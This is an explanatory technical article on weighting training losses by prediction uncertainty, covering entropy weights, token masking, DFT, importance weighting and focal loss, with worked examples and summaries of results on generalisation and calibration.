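# Uncertainty-weighted training: when focusing the loss on high-entropy predictions helps or hurts generalisation

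## What it means to weight training by uncertainty

Uncertainty-weighted training methods give more weight to the predictions a neural network is least sure of. A network learns from a very large number of predictions, such as an image classifier's label for each picture or a language model's prediction of each token (a word or part of a word). Most of these soon become easy. After "the United States of", for example, a language model gives nearly all of the probability to "America", and it learns almost nothing from another copy of the phrase. Uncertainty-weighted methods focus training on the predictions that are still uncertain, and aim to improve generalisation, which is how well the model does on inputs it has not seen.

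Focusing the loss on uncertain predictions may not improve generalisation. Some predictions are uncertain because the model has more to learn, and others because the outcome is unpredictable or the label is wrong. Unweighted training also already responds to uncertainty.

### Training on an average

A classifier or a language model ends in a list of raw scores, called logits, one for each option. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Training then looks up the probability q that the model gave to the target, meaning the correct label or the token that really came next. The loss for that prediction is the cross-entropy:

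ℓ = −log q

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. It is 0 when the model assigns the target a probability of 1, 0.693 at a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01. The training objective is the unweighted average over N predictions, L = (1/N) Σ ℓₜ.

Gradient descent lowers this average in small steps. Each step computes the gradient (how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly) on a batch of examples, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the update averages the contributions of the individual predictions. Weighting a prediction changes the size of its contribution.

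### Entropy, target probability and loss

Predictive entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is a sum over all options k and does not depend on the label. It is zero when one option has all the probability and reaches log K when K options share it equally. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on the difference between entropy, which describes how open a position is to different continuations, and the target probability, which describes how well the model fits one particular continuation.

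The target probability q and the loss both depend on the label, and they rank predictions in the same order because the loss falls as q rises. Their scales differ greatly, however. A fall in q from 0.99 to 0.5 adds 0.68 to the loss, almost exactly as much as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01. A weight proportional to the loss therefore heavily emphasises the most extreme misses, while a weight proportional to 1 − q is nearly the same at 0.02 as at 0.01.

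Entropy can differ from both. Suppose the target gets a probability of 0.01. The model may have spread its probability evenly over a hundred options, or it may have put 0.99 on a single other option. The loss is 4.6 either way, but the entropy is 4.6 nats in the first case and 0.056 in the second. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with two prompts in *Error Norm Truncation*. After "I live in a", the model divides its probability between the target "house" and other sensible words. After "Capital of Maryland is", the training text has "Baltimore", and a model that has learned the right answer, Annapolis, gives the target very little probability.

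Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call the second situation a confident conflict, meaning that the model is nearly certain of one answer but the training target is another. They plotted entropy against target probability and found a clear cluster of confident conflicts in text from an outside source, while tokens in text the model had generated itself had either high probability or high entropy.

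### Soft weights, hard selection and the denominator

The weighted loss multiplies each prediction's loss by a number:

L = (1/N) Σ wₜ ℓₜ

When every wₜ equals 1, this is ordinary training. A soft weight varies continuously. Diao and colleagues set theirs to the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens divided by ln 20 (about 3.0), which gives a number between 0 and 1. Hard selection, or masking, uses only the values 1 and 0, so each prediction either keeps its full gradient or contributes none. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) kept the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a model trains on its own answers and an automatic check rewards the correct ones. Some regression methods instead give uncertain points less weight by dividing each point's loss by its predicted variance.

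Training software normally treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Li, He and colleagues (2026) write their general formula for weighted fine-tuning this way in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, and an example shows why. Suppose a model gives the target a probability of 0.01 and one other option 0.99. Entropy times loss is 0.258. If the target's probability drops to 0.005, the product falls to 0.167. If the gradient included the weight's own changes, training could therefore lower the product by making the model more certain of the wrong answer. A fixed positive weight can change the size of the push towards the target but cannot reverse it.

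The effect of a mask also depends on the denominator used to average the loss. Suppose a batch holds 1,000 tokens and a mask keeps 200. Dividing the remaining losses by 1,000 leaves each kept token's contribution to the gradient unchanged. Dividing by 200 multiplies it by five, as if the learning rate had been raised fivefold for those tokens and set to zero for the rest. Wang and colleagues divide by all tokens, while Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, divide by the kept tokens in their main masking runs. Li, Wu and colleagues also tested both denominators with a mask that kept the 20% of tokens for which the model spread its attention most widely over the earlier text, a different quantity from predictive entropy. When they divided by all tokens, learning was weak and the model's responses often shrank to almost nothing. When they divided by kept tokens, the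 gradient spiked and response lengths fluctuated. Neither run worked, and a comparison that changes the mask and the denominator together cannot separate their effects.

Soft weights raise the same issue less visibly. Under the formula of Diao and colleagues, a prediction split evenly between two tokens gets a weight of only 0.693/3.0, or 0.23, and most tokens get far less. The whole update therefore shrinks unless something compensates. Whether weighting also changes the model that training settles on is a separate question.

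### What cross-entropy does before any weight

The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits has a simple form. Written in terms of the logits z, the loss is

ℓ = −z(target) + log Σ exp(zₖ)

Differentiate with respect to one logit zₖ. The second term gives exp(zₖ) divided by the total, which is just pₖ. The first term gives −1 if k is the target and 0 otherwise. So the gradient is the vector of probabilities minus the one-hot target, a vector with 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. Its squared length is

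1 − 2q + Σ pₖ²

Backpropagation then carries the logit gradient back to the parameters. The parameter gradient also depends on the layers in between, so it is not strictly proportional to the logit gradient, but it is near zero when the logit gradient is near zero.

The last column shows the gradient multiplied by H/ln 2, an entropy weight scaled so that a tie between the two options gets 1.

| Probability of the target | Entropy | Loss | Squared gradient norm | Gradient norm | Norm after entropy weight |
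|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.010 | 0.0002 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 4.605 | 1.96 | 1.400 | 0.113 |

Plain cross-entropy already gives the confident, correct prediction a gradient fifty times smaller than the tie's, and an entropy weight shrinks it further. The big change is in the bottom row, where the confident conflict's gradient falls from about twice the tie's to about a sixth of it. In this example, the entropy weight mainly reduces the influence of confident conflicts, although it is usually described as increasing the influence of uncertain predictions.

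Whether that reduction helps depends on whether the model or the label is right. Diao and colleagues want it, because they think forcing a model to fit such targets overwrites general knowledge it already had. Zhuang, Pan and colleagues (2026), who study reinforcement learning on images and video in *DEEPO*, worry instead that confident mistakes most need correcting but get the weakest correction. Yu and colleagues also want strong emphasis on positions where the model is sure and wrong. Neither entropy nor loss is enough to tell whether the model or the label is right. As Li, He and colleagues point out about supervised fine-tuning (SFT, further training of a pretrained model on example responses), an unlikely target may be valuable new information or a bad label.

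The error norm, the length of the probabilities-minus-target vector, can also distinguish conflicts from uncertainty. Its maximum is √2, about 1.41, and only a confident conflict comes close. The even spread over a hundred options has the same loss as the conflict in the table, but its norm is 0.995, compared with 1.40 for the conflict. *Error Norm Truncation* uses this difference to drop tokens whose norm exceeds a threshold. This hard selection targets conflicts and keeps tokens that are merely uncertain.

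### When the labels come from the model itself

So far the target could be anything. Now suppose that the model samples the target from its own probabilities, as it does when it trains on text it has generated. Researchers call such text on-policy data. Option k then becomes the target with probability pₖ, so the average value of q is Σ pₖ². Putting this into the formula for the squared length gives

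1 − 2 Σ pₖ² + Σ pₖ² = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Zhuang and colleagues state this identity. The expected squared gradient norm is 0.0198 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.5 for an even split, about 25 times as much. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 1 − exp(−H) on this quantity, where H is the Shannon entropy, so low entropy guarantees a small gradient on average.

On-policy labels still sometimes conflict with the model's prediction, but only as often as its own probabilities dictate. At the 0.99/0.01 position, the unlikely option comes up on average once in a hundred draws and produces a squared gradient norm of 1.96, which accounts for 99% of the expected total. Labels in outside text can conflict with the model more often. If they did so at one in ten of these near-certain positions, the average squared norm would be 0.196, about ten times the on-policy figure.

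Wang and colleagues collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, produced on competition mathematics problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth were above 0.672. By the bound above, the expected squared norm for the bottom half is less than 0.01 per token. The on-policy gradient is therefore already concentrated on the uncertain positions, so a mask that drops the confident ones removes less of it than the number of dropped tokens suggests.

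In reinforcement learning, however, the pushes would cancel on average if the model trained on its own samples with no reward, because the average of the sampled one-hot vectors is exactly the model's probabilities. Rewards prevent this by weighting the pushes differently. The common algorithm GRPO multiplies the push on every token in a response by a score that compares the response's reward with the others in its group. The identity therefore describes how far a reward can move each token. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) reaches the same pattern by looking at the sampled token. The push scales with one minus that token's probability, which tends to be larger where entropy is high.

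### Uncertainty that training can remove, and uncertainty it cannot

Entropy also doesn't show whether uncertainty can be reduced. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare two questions. Will a fair coin land heads or tails? Does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? Someone who knows no Swahili would give each answer a probability of one half, so the entropy is 0.693 nats in both cases. A dictionary would settle the second question, but no amount of study would settle the first. Uncertainty that more training or data would remove is called reducible, or epistemic. Uncertainty that remains for any model, because the outcome varies or the label is noise, is called irreducible, or aleatoric.

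A single probability distribution cannot distinguish reducible from irreducible uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin of unknown bias: if every bias is equally likely, the probability of heads is one half, the same as for a coin known to be fair. Telling the two apart requires information about how much evidence supports the prediction. *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier, 2019) applies this distinction to active learning, where a learner chooses which examples to have labelled and often picks those with the highest entropy. The paper's method scores both kinds of uncertainty according to how many different models remain plausible given the nearby training examples. With one positive and one negative example nearby, its formulas give 0.62 for the reducible part and 0.38 for the irreducible part. With ten of each, they give 0.33 and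 0.67. The estimated probability is one half in both cases, so entropy ranks them equally, but an extra label is much more useful in the first.

Weighting by entropy increases the gradient from facts the model hasn't learned, but also from tokens that are inherently unpredictable. Yu and colleagues inserted noise tokens into training text and checked which tokens different weighting rules ranked highest. The top 10% by an entropy-based weight contained 55% of the noise, and the top 10% by a weight based on target probability contained 40%. Repeating the same data may make this worse. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports that over several passes through a limited dataset, the loss on low-entropy tokens quickly fell to near zero and stayed there, while the damage to performance came mainly from high-entropy tokens, whose loss rose.

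The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is also not fixed. Two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate perfectly once the learner has a second, so uncertainty that looked irreducible can be due to a missing input. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) challenges the usual definition with a case where no amount of data from the distribution the model will face removes a lack of knowledge, but a single sample from outside that distribution does. Weighting cannot supply that sample, because it only changes how much each existing example counts in training.

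### Why do it, and what would count as success

One argument for weighting is that many easy predictions can together outweigh an uncertain one. If 99 predictions give their targets a probability of 0.99 and one gives its target 0.5, the easy ones make up 59% of the summed loss. If their gradients point the same way, their combined gradient is about twice that of the uncertain one. Computation is limited too, so a run that spends most of its updates on what the model already gets right may stop before it has learned the rest. Rare decisions can also matter more than their number suggests. Wang and colleagues found that the highest-entropy tokens in mathematical reasoning, which they call forking tokens, were often words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", where an argument can change direction. The lowest-entropy tokens mostly completed a word or expression already under way.

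A method built on this reasoning can raise accuracy overall, move error from one kind of input to another, or change nothing, and the published averages do not always show which. When Wang and colleagues trained on the top 20% of tokens by entropy, their 32-billion-parameter model rose from 66.6% to 70.7% on average across six mathematics benchmarks, which looks like a real gain. Their 8-billion-parameter model went from 53.7% to 54.2%, which is close to no effect. Li, Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on an 8-billion-parameter model, with different training data and stricter marking, and the average was again flat, at 34.35 against 34.39 for training on all tokens. That average combined a fall from 5.8 to 1.8 on the hard AIME competition problems with a rise from 71.8 to 74.4 on the easier MATH set.

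Comparisons also need a baseline that keeps the same share of predictions but picks them at random. In a separate set of runs, Li, Wu and colleagues kept a random 20% of tokens and scored 42.6, against 43.6 for full training. So if a method matches full training with 20% of the tokens, that is only weak evidence that it chose the right ones.

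## What a weight changes in the trained model

Training stops changing a prediction when the loss gradients acting on it cancel. A weight can change the prediction at which they cancel, or change only how quickly training reaches it. Both effects are easiest to see in a model that makes a single prediction.

### Where the pushes cancel

Suppose an input has two possible labels, A and B, and A is correct with probability r = 0.8. Let p be the probability the model gives to A. The model is flexible enough to set p for this input without changing its other predictions. It trains on a steady supply of fresh examples, and we again treat the weight as a constant in the gradient.

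When the label is A, the push on A's logit is 1 − p. When the label is B, it is −p. If the two cases carry weights w(A) and w(B), the average push is

r·w(A)·(1 − p) − (1 − r)·w(B)·p

Setting this to zero gives the odds at which training comes to rest:

p/(1 − p) = r/(1 − r) × w(A)/w(B)

Without weights, p settles at 0.8. With weights, the predicted odds settle at the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the labels' weights, so weighting biases the prediction only if the labels have different weights.

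An entropy weight depends only on p, so both labels get the same weight and p still settles at 0.8.

A weight of (1 − q)², where q is again the probability the model gave to the label that came up, does depend on the label. It equals (1 − p)² when the label is A and p² when it is B. The pushes then balance when r(1 − p)³ = (1 − r)p³, so the odds are the cube root of 4, about 1.59, and p is about 0.61, which leaves the model less sure than it should be. The focal loss uses the same weight but normally also differentiates through it. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) derives a closed-form map from the predictions of a model trained with focal loss back to the true rates. By that map, the model would settle at about 0.63 here.

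A weight of q goes the other way. It equals p when the label is A and 1 − p when it is B, and the average push becomes

r·p·(1 − p) − (1 − r)·(1 − p)·p = (2r − 1)·p·(1 − p)

With r = 0.8 this is 0.6·p·(1 − p), which is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so training drives p to 1. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that when there are many options, DFT, a fine-tuning method that uses this weight, puts all the probability on the single most common continuation, as long as the model gave it some probability at the start.

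This happens because q times the gradient of −log q is the gradient of −q, so training in effect minimises 1 − q. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) points out that this loss is the mean absolute error up to a constant factor, and that it is robust to label noise. This helps if the 20% of B labels are annotation mistakes, because the correct probability for the other label is then 1. But if B is a good continuation that people choose a fifth of the time, the model has wrongly learned to rule it out.

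| Weight | Average push on A's logit | Where p settles | Push at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | r − p | 0.80 | 0.790 |
| Entropy, H/ln 2 | (H/ln 2)(r − p) | 0.80 | 0.064 |
| (1 − q)² | r(1 − p)³ − (1 − r)p³ | 0.61 | 0.776 |
| q | (2r − 1)p(1 − p) | 1.00 | 0.006 |

None of these weights changes which label the model ranks first once training has converged, so its top-choice accuracy stays the same. They do change the probabilities, which matters for uses such as sampling. A language model that samples its output would produce B 39% of the time after training with (1 − q)², and never after training with q.

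Measurements on a real model show the same order. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several weighting rules and measured the average entropy of its predictions on problems from the 2024 AIME competition. Entropy was highest after a rule that emphasises low-probability targets, rose mildly after plain fine-tuning and entropy weighting, and collapsed after DFT.

### The cost of an entropy weight

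An entropy weight shrinks the gradient when a confident prediction conflicts with the label. This hurts when the model is wrong, as the last column of the table shows. At p = 0.01, with a true rate of 0.8, the weight cuts the gradient from 0.79 to 0.064, a factor of about twelve. As p falls to zero, the entropy does too, so a model that is certain and wrong gets no gradient, whereas the unweighted gradient would be at its largest.

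Therefore 0.8 is correct in principle, but training may not reach it in practice. If the two logits were themselves the parameters, gradient descent with small steps would need about three times as many steps with the entropy weight as without it to raise p from 0.01 to 0.5, and about seventy times as many to raise it from 0.0001 to 0.5.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) derives the target distribution that would give plain cross-entropy the same gradient as the weighted loss. For any weight w between 0 and 1, that target is w times the label plus (1 − w) times the model's current probabilities. A small weight therefore trains the model mostly towards what it already predicts. For example, if the weight is q, the probability the model gives the label, and q is 0.01, the target for that label is only about 0.02.

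### When predictions share parameters

A real network cannot set each prediction separately because its predictions share parameters. A fixed positive weight cannot reverse the direction in which a token's loss pushes that token's logits, but Li, He and colleagues show that the update also moves the logits at other tokens, and may do so in either direction. Giving one token more weight can therefore worsen the predictions at others.

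In the extreme case, a model must give answer A the same probability p in two equally large groups. A is right 90% of the time in the predictable group and 50% of the time in the coin-flip group. With equal weights, the gradients cancel when (0.9 − p) + (0.5 − p) = 0, so p = 0.7. Tripling the weight of the coin-flip group changes the condition to (0.9 − p) + 3(0.5 − p) = 0, so p = 0.6.

The weighting lowers the coin-flip group's expected loss from 0.780 to 0.714 and raises the predictable group's from 0.441 to 0.551. The average rises from 0.611 to 0.632 because equal weights already minimise it. Whether this is a good trade depends on which group matters more, which cannot be determined from these losses.

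Entropy weighting would not make this trade, because both groups get the same p and therefore the same entropy and weight. It can shift emphasis between groups only if the model already predicts them differently, and then it favours the group whose predictions have higher entropy. In this example, that would be the group whose uncertainty training cannot remove. With a separate probability for each group, the model would reach 0.9 and 0.5 under any fixed positive weights.

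### Networks that fit every training example

Modern networks are often large enough to memorise the label of every training example, which leaves no trade-off on the training set for a weight to change. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested the effect of weights in that situation. They used a fixed weight for each class, not one based on uncertainty, but the same difficulty applies to any weight.

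In the main experiment they trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They tried 17 weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, trained for 1,000 epochs (passes over the data), and repeated each run with nine random seeds. Early in training, the network called more test images dogs when dogs had a heavier weight. By the end, there was no clear relation between the weight and the number of images it called dogs.

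The networks also came to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random seed. The two numbers are not exactly comparable, because the 82% is based on majority votes over the nine seeds, which removes some random variation. Still, a 256-fold weight seems to have mattered no more than random initialisation.

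The pattern held for a small network on two-dimensional points and for BERT, a pretrained language model, on a paraphrase recognition task. It also held when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the image labels, because the network memorised the wrong labels.

They then looked for conditions that bring the weights back:

- L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, restored part of the effect.
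- Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using the statistics of each batch, also preserved some of it. A residual network with batch normalisation still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs, and the same network without it did not.
- Dropout, which switches off hidden units at random during training, made no difference.

Byrd and Lipton call the L2 result perplexing because it makes the strength of a weight depend on a setting that was not meant to control it. They could not fully explain the effect of batch normalisation.

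Deleting part of one class from the training set had a lasting effect. The network leaned towards the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not correct the bias. This matters for hard selection, because a mask that never keeps an example the model is certain about is closer to deleting that example than to giving it a small weight.

### Why the weights fade

Byrd and Lipton took their hypothesis from a theorem about linear classifiers. When a linear classifier gets every training example right, its loss is still above zero, and scaling up its parameters always lowers the loss by making every prediction more confident. So the parameters keep growing during training. An example's margin m is the amount by which the correct label's logit exceeds the other label's. When m is large, the example's loss is close to e^(−m), so the examples with the smallest margins soon make up nearly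 all of the total loss. Training then moves the decision boundary towards the max-margin boundary, which keeps the closest examples as far away as possible.

A weight acts as a shift in the example's margin. Multiplying the loss by 256 gives 256·e^(−m) ≈ e^(−(m − 5.5)), so the example behaves as if its margin were 5.5 smaller. That shift is large when margins are around 3 and negligible when they are in the hundreds. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) also explains the effect through duplication. A weight of 3 is the same as including the example three times, and copies of a point do not move the max-margin boundary.

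Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that for linear models on separable data, meaning data that the model can classify perfectly, training converges to the max-margin direction under any bounded positive weights. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so squaring the number of steps only halves it. The bound is smaller when the examples nearest the boundary get more weight, which suggests that emphasising hard examples can speed up training without changing where it ends. For neural networks, the paper shows that the margin reaches the same maximum under any such weights when the regularisation is very weak.

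Uncertainty weights also change from step to step during training, a case that Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) cover in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training. Their argument is simplest for a linear regression with more parameters than examples. Every update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the model can only move within the space those inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits every label, so any weights that bring the training error to zero lead to that point. The result carries over to very wide networks.

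Regularisation lets the weights substantially change the trained model only if it is strong enough to raise the training error. In Zhai and colleagues' analysis of regression, if the regularised model still gets its training error below ε, its predictions differ from those of unweighted training by at most an amount on the order of √ε. When they trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits with a small L2 penalty, weighted and unweighted training reached the same parameters. When the penalty was a hundred times larger, the parameters differed and the training loss no longer went to zero.

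Most of these theorems assume that the weights stay above zero, but an uncertainty weight approaches zero as the model becomes certain. Their conclusion probably still holds in simple cases. With two labels, the gradient from an example with a large margin m shrinks like e^(−m) without a weight, like (1 + m)·e^(−2m) with an entropy weight and like e^(−3m) with (1 − q)². All three still decay exponentially. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues argue that this exponential tail is why weights lose their effect. When they replaced cross-entropy with a loss that falls off as a power of the margin, the weights kept their effect, and test accuracy rose by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy.

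Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment for 500 epochs with weights up to 128:1 and reproduced most of the original findings. Networks trained with different weights converged to the same share of dog predictions by around epoch 230. L2 regularisation again restored part of the effect of weighting, but only when the two classes were equally common. Dropout did not restore it. On imbalanced CIFAR-10 data, neither weighting alone nor weighting with L2 corrected the bias. Vo used only three seeds per setting, so this is a modest replication.

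### Where weights keep their effect

Few training runs last long enough to reach these limits. Byrd and Lipton note that people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, while the most heavily weighted BERT models needed more than 100 to settle. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studied the early phase by training a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other at step 183. With weights that favoured the rare digits, it improved on all of them together and had learned the distinctions by step 70.

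In their simplified model, which uses squared loss, the delay arises because the time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly the training labels express it. If common classes are R times as frequent as rare ones, the slowest distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the fastest, or 3.2 times for R = 10. Weighting by the inverse square root of class frequency reduces this ratio to at most 1.41 for any R. However, Zhai and colleagues cite benchmarks on real applications where weighted methods did not significantly beat unweighted training even with early stopping.

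The effect of weights also lasts when the model cannot fit the training data. Xu and colleagues prove that on the part of a dataset that a linear model cannot separate, the weights determine the solution it converges to. Vo trained models on two interlocking crescents of points. Logistic regression, which can only draw a straight line, had a boundary that still depended on the weights after 10,000 epochs, while a small neural network separated the crescents and reached the same boundary under every weighting. Label noise preserves the effect only when there is more noise than the network can memorise. Byrd and Lipton's experiments with flipped labels show that noise alone is not enough. Text often meets this condition because the same few words appear many times with different continuations.

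Limited capacity has a similar effect, and it can require larger weights than the ratio of class frequencies. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, consider retraining only the last layer of a large network, which has fewer parameters than there are examples, but not far fewer. With one parameter for every five examples and a rare class that makes up 20% of the data, the usual weight on that class is 4, the ratio of the frequencies, but their formula for squared loss gives 7. If the rare class is small enough relative to the number of parameters, no finite weight equalises the errors of the two classes.

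Statisticians have long used importance weights, which multiply each example's loss by how much more likely its input is at test time than in training. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe these weights as unbiased but often unstable. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that they are unnecessary when the model class contains the true function. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that in this case no method can beat unweighted training by more than a constant factor, but finds that weighting can be the best choice when the model class does not contain the true function. An entropy weight is also a weight on inputs, so one would expect it to help the final model mostly where the model is too simple for the task.

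Language models typically see most of their pretraining data about once, so they have little chance to memorise it, and each weight works roughly like a separate learning rate for one kind of text. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) tested this on 30 billion tokens, seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, changing only the weighting rule. The rule gives more weight to the domain with the *lower* loss, the reverse of focusing on data with high loss. Its weights stayed close to fixed ratios of 1:2 and 1:3, and the final result was about the same as that of a run that used 1:2 throughout.

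## Focal loss and MiLe loss: turning down the easy predictions

Focal loss, the best-known way of giving confident, correct predictions less weight, comes from object detection, the task of finding and labelling every object in a photograph. Two-stage detectors first pick out one or two thousand likely regions and classify only those. One-stage detectors are simpler and faster because they classify a grid of about 100,000 overlapping regions in a single step. Only a few of these regions contain an object, and the network soon learns to recognise most of the rest as background. In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) argued that this imbalance between objects and background was the main reason one-stage detectors were less accurate than two-stage ones.

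### How large the discount is

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the target probability q grows:

ℓ = −(1 − q)^γ log q

The exponent γ sets how strongly the loss is reduced, and γ = 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, the loss is 100 times smaller than under cross-entropy for a region at q = 0.9 and about 1,000 times smaller at q = 0.968, while a badly misclassified region keeps nearly all of its loss.

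Suppose an image has 100,000 background regions at q = 0.9 and 100 object regions at q = 0.1. Under cross-entropy, the background contributes 10,536 nats and the objects 230, so 98% of the loce comes from regions the network already classifies correctly. Under focal loss with γ = 2, the totals are 105 and 187. The gradient shrinks less than the loss because the focal factor (1 − q)^γ also depends on q and adds its own term to the gradient. Compared with cross-entropy, the gradient is about 35 times smaller at q = 0.9 and about 1.2 times larger at q = 0.1. The background's total gradient on the logits falls from 111 times that of the objects to 2.6 times.

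Lin and colleagues contrast focal loss with robust losses, which give less weight to examples with large errors because they may be outliers. Focal loss gives less weight to examples with small errors, so a mislabelled region keeps its influence.

### The detection experiments

Lin and colleagues trained their detector, RetinaNet, on COCO, a standard collection of photographs with labelled objects. They scored it by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. Their first run with plain cross-entropy diverged. They fixed this by initialising the last layer so that every region started with a 0.01 probability of being an object, and left the loss unchanged.

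| Network | Training method | AP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 30.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy, object regions weighted 3:1 | 31.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Focal loss, γ = 0.5 | 32.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Focal loss, γ = 2 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Focal loss, γ = 5 | 32.2 |
| ResNet-101 | Hard-example mining, best setting | 32.8 |
| ResNet-101 | Focal loss, γ = 2 | 36.0 |

Giving objects more weight than background gained less than one point. With γ = 2, the best setting instead gave each background region three times the class weight of each object region. The problem seems to have been the number of easy regions more than the rarity of objects.

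Hard-example mining keeps only the regions with the highest loss. Its AP ranged from 27.6 to 32.8, depending on how many regions it kept and how strictly it removed overlapping ones. A version that enforced three background regions for every object did no better than 31.1. Lin and colleagues tuned all the methods on the same 5,000 images that they used for these comparisons, but focal loss's lead of about three points is large next to the differences between neighbouring settings. On a separate test set, a longer-trained RetinaNet scored 39.1, against 33.2 for the best earlier one-stage detector and 36.8 for the best two-stage detector in their comparison. These gains came on a task with an extreme surplus of easy examples.

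The exact formula matters little. One variant, which applies cross-entropy to logits multiplied by four and divides the result by four, reached 33.9. This loss is still minimised at the true rates, provided the probabilities are computed from the multiplied logits. Focal loss is minimised at shifted probabilities, as *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* (2026) proves in general terms, but the variant's result suggests that the detection gain does not depend on this shift.

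### Why focal loss also raises entropy

Three years later, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, connected the loss to entropy regularisation, which rewards a model for spreading out its probabilities. For γ of at least 1, Bernoulli's inequality gives (1 − q)^γ ≥ 1 − γq. Multiplying both sides by −log q, which is never negative, gives

ℓ(focal) ≥ −log q + γ q log q

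The quantity −q log q is the target's own contribution to the entropy H. The other options' contributions cannot be negative, so

ℓ(focal) ≥ −log q − γH

The right-hand side is cross-entropy minus γ times the prediction's entropy, and focal loss is an upper bound on it. But lowering focal loss does not necessarily lower the right-hand side, and the bound is loose. With two options, q = 0.9 and γ = 2, focal loss is 0.001 and the right-hand side is −0.545. When each input has a single fixed label, focal loss is still lowest at q = 1, where the entropy is zero.

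The gradient gives a more direct explanation. Mukhoti and colleagues show that the focal gradient in the last layer equals the cross-entropy gradient times

g = (1 − q)^γ − γ q (1 − q)^(γ−1) log q

With γ = 3, g is above 1 while q is below about 0.25, so focal loss raises very low probabilities faster than cross-entropy does. At q = 0.9, g is about 0.004, so the network still moves towards certainty, but very slowly.

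Focal loss slows the growth of a network's parameters after it has fitted its training labels. Mukhoti and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of images in each of ten classes. With cross-entropy, the average loss on test images rose after epoch 150, entirely because the network became more confident in its wrong answers. With focal loss the rise was much smaller. The last layer's parameters were at first larger with focal loss than with cross-entropy, but ended up smaller.

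### Better calibration, the same accuracy

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

The usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number chosen on validation data after training. It leaves the top-ranked class unchanged, so it has no effect on accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues compared cross-entropy with a focal loss that used γ = 5 when q was below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. Their ResNet-50 results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

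| Training | Test error | Calibration error | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 350 epochs | 4.95 | 4.35 | 1.35 |
| Focal loss, 350 epochs | 4.98 | 1.55 | 0.95 |
| Cross-entropy, stopped at epoch 151 | 7.34 | 1.69 | – |
| Focal loss, stopped at epoch 257 | 5.52 | 0.85 | – |

Test error barely changed, while calibration error fell by almost two-thirds. The last two rows show the epochs with the best calibration on validation images. Stopping early gave cross-entropy nearly the same calibration as full focal training, but added 2.4 points of test error. Temperature scaling cut focal loss's calibration advantage from 2.8 points to 0.4.

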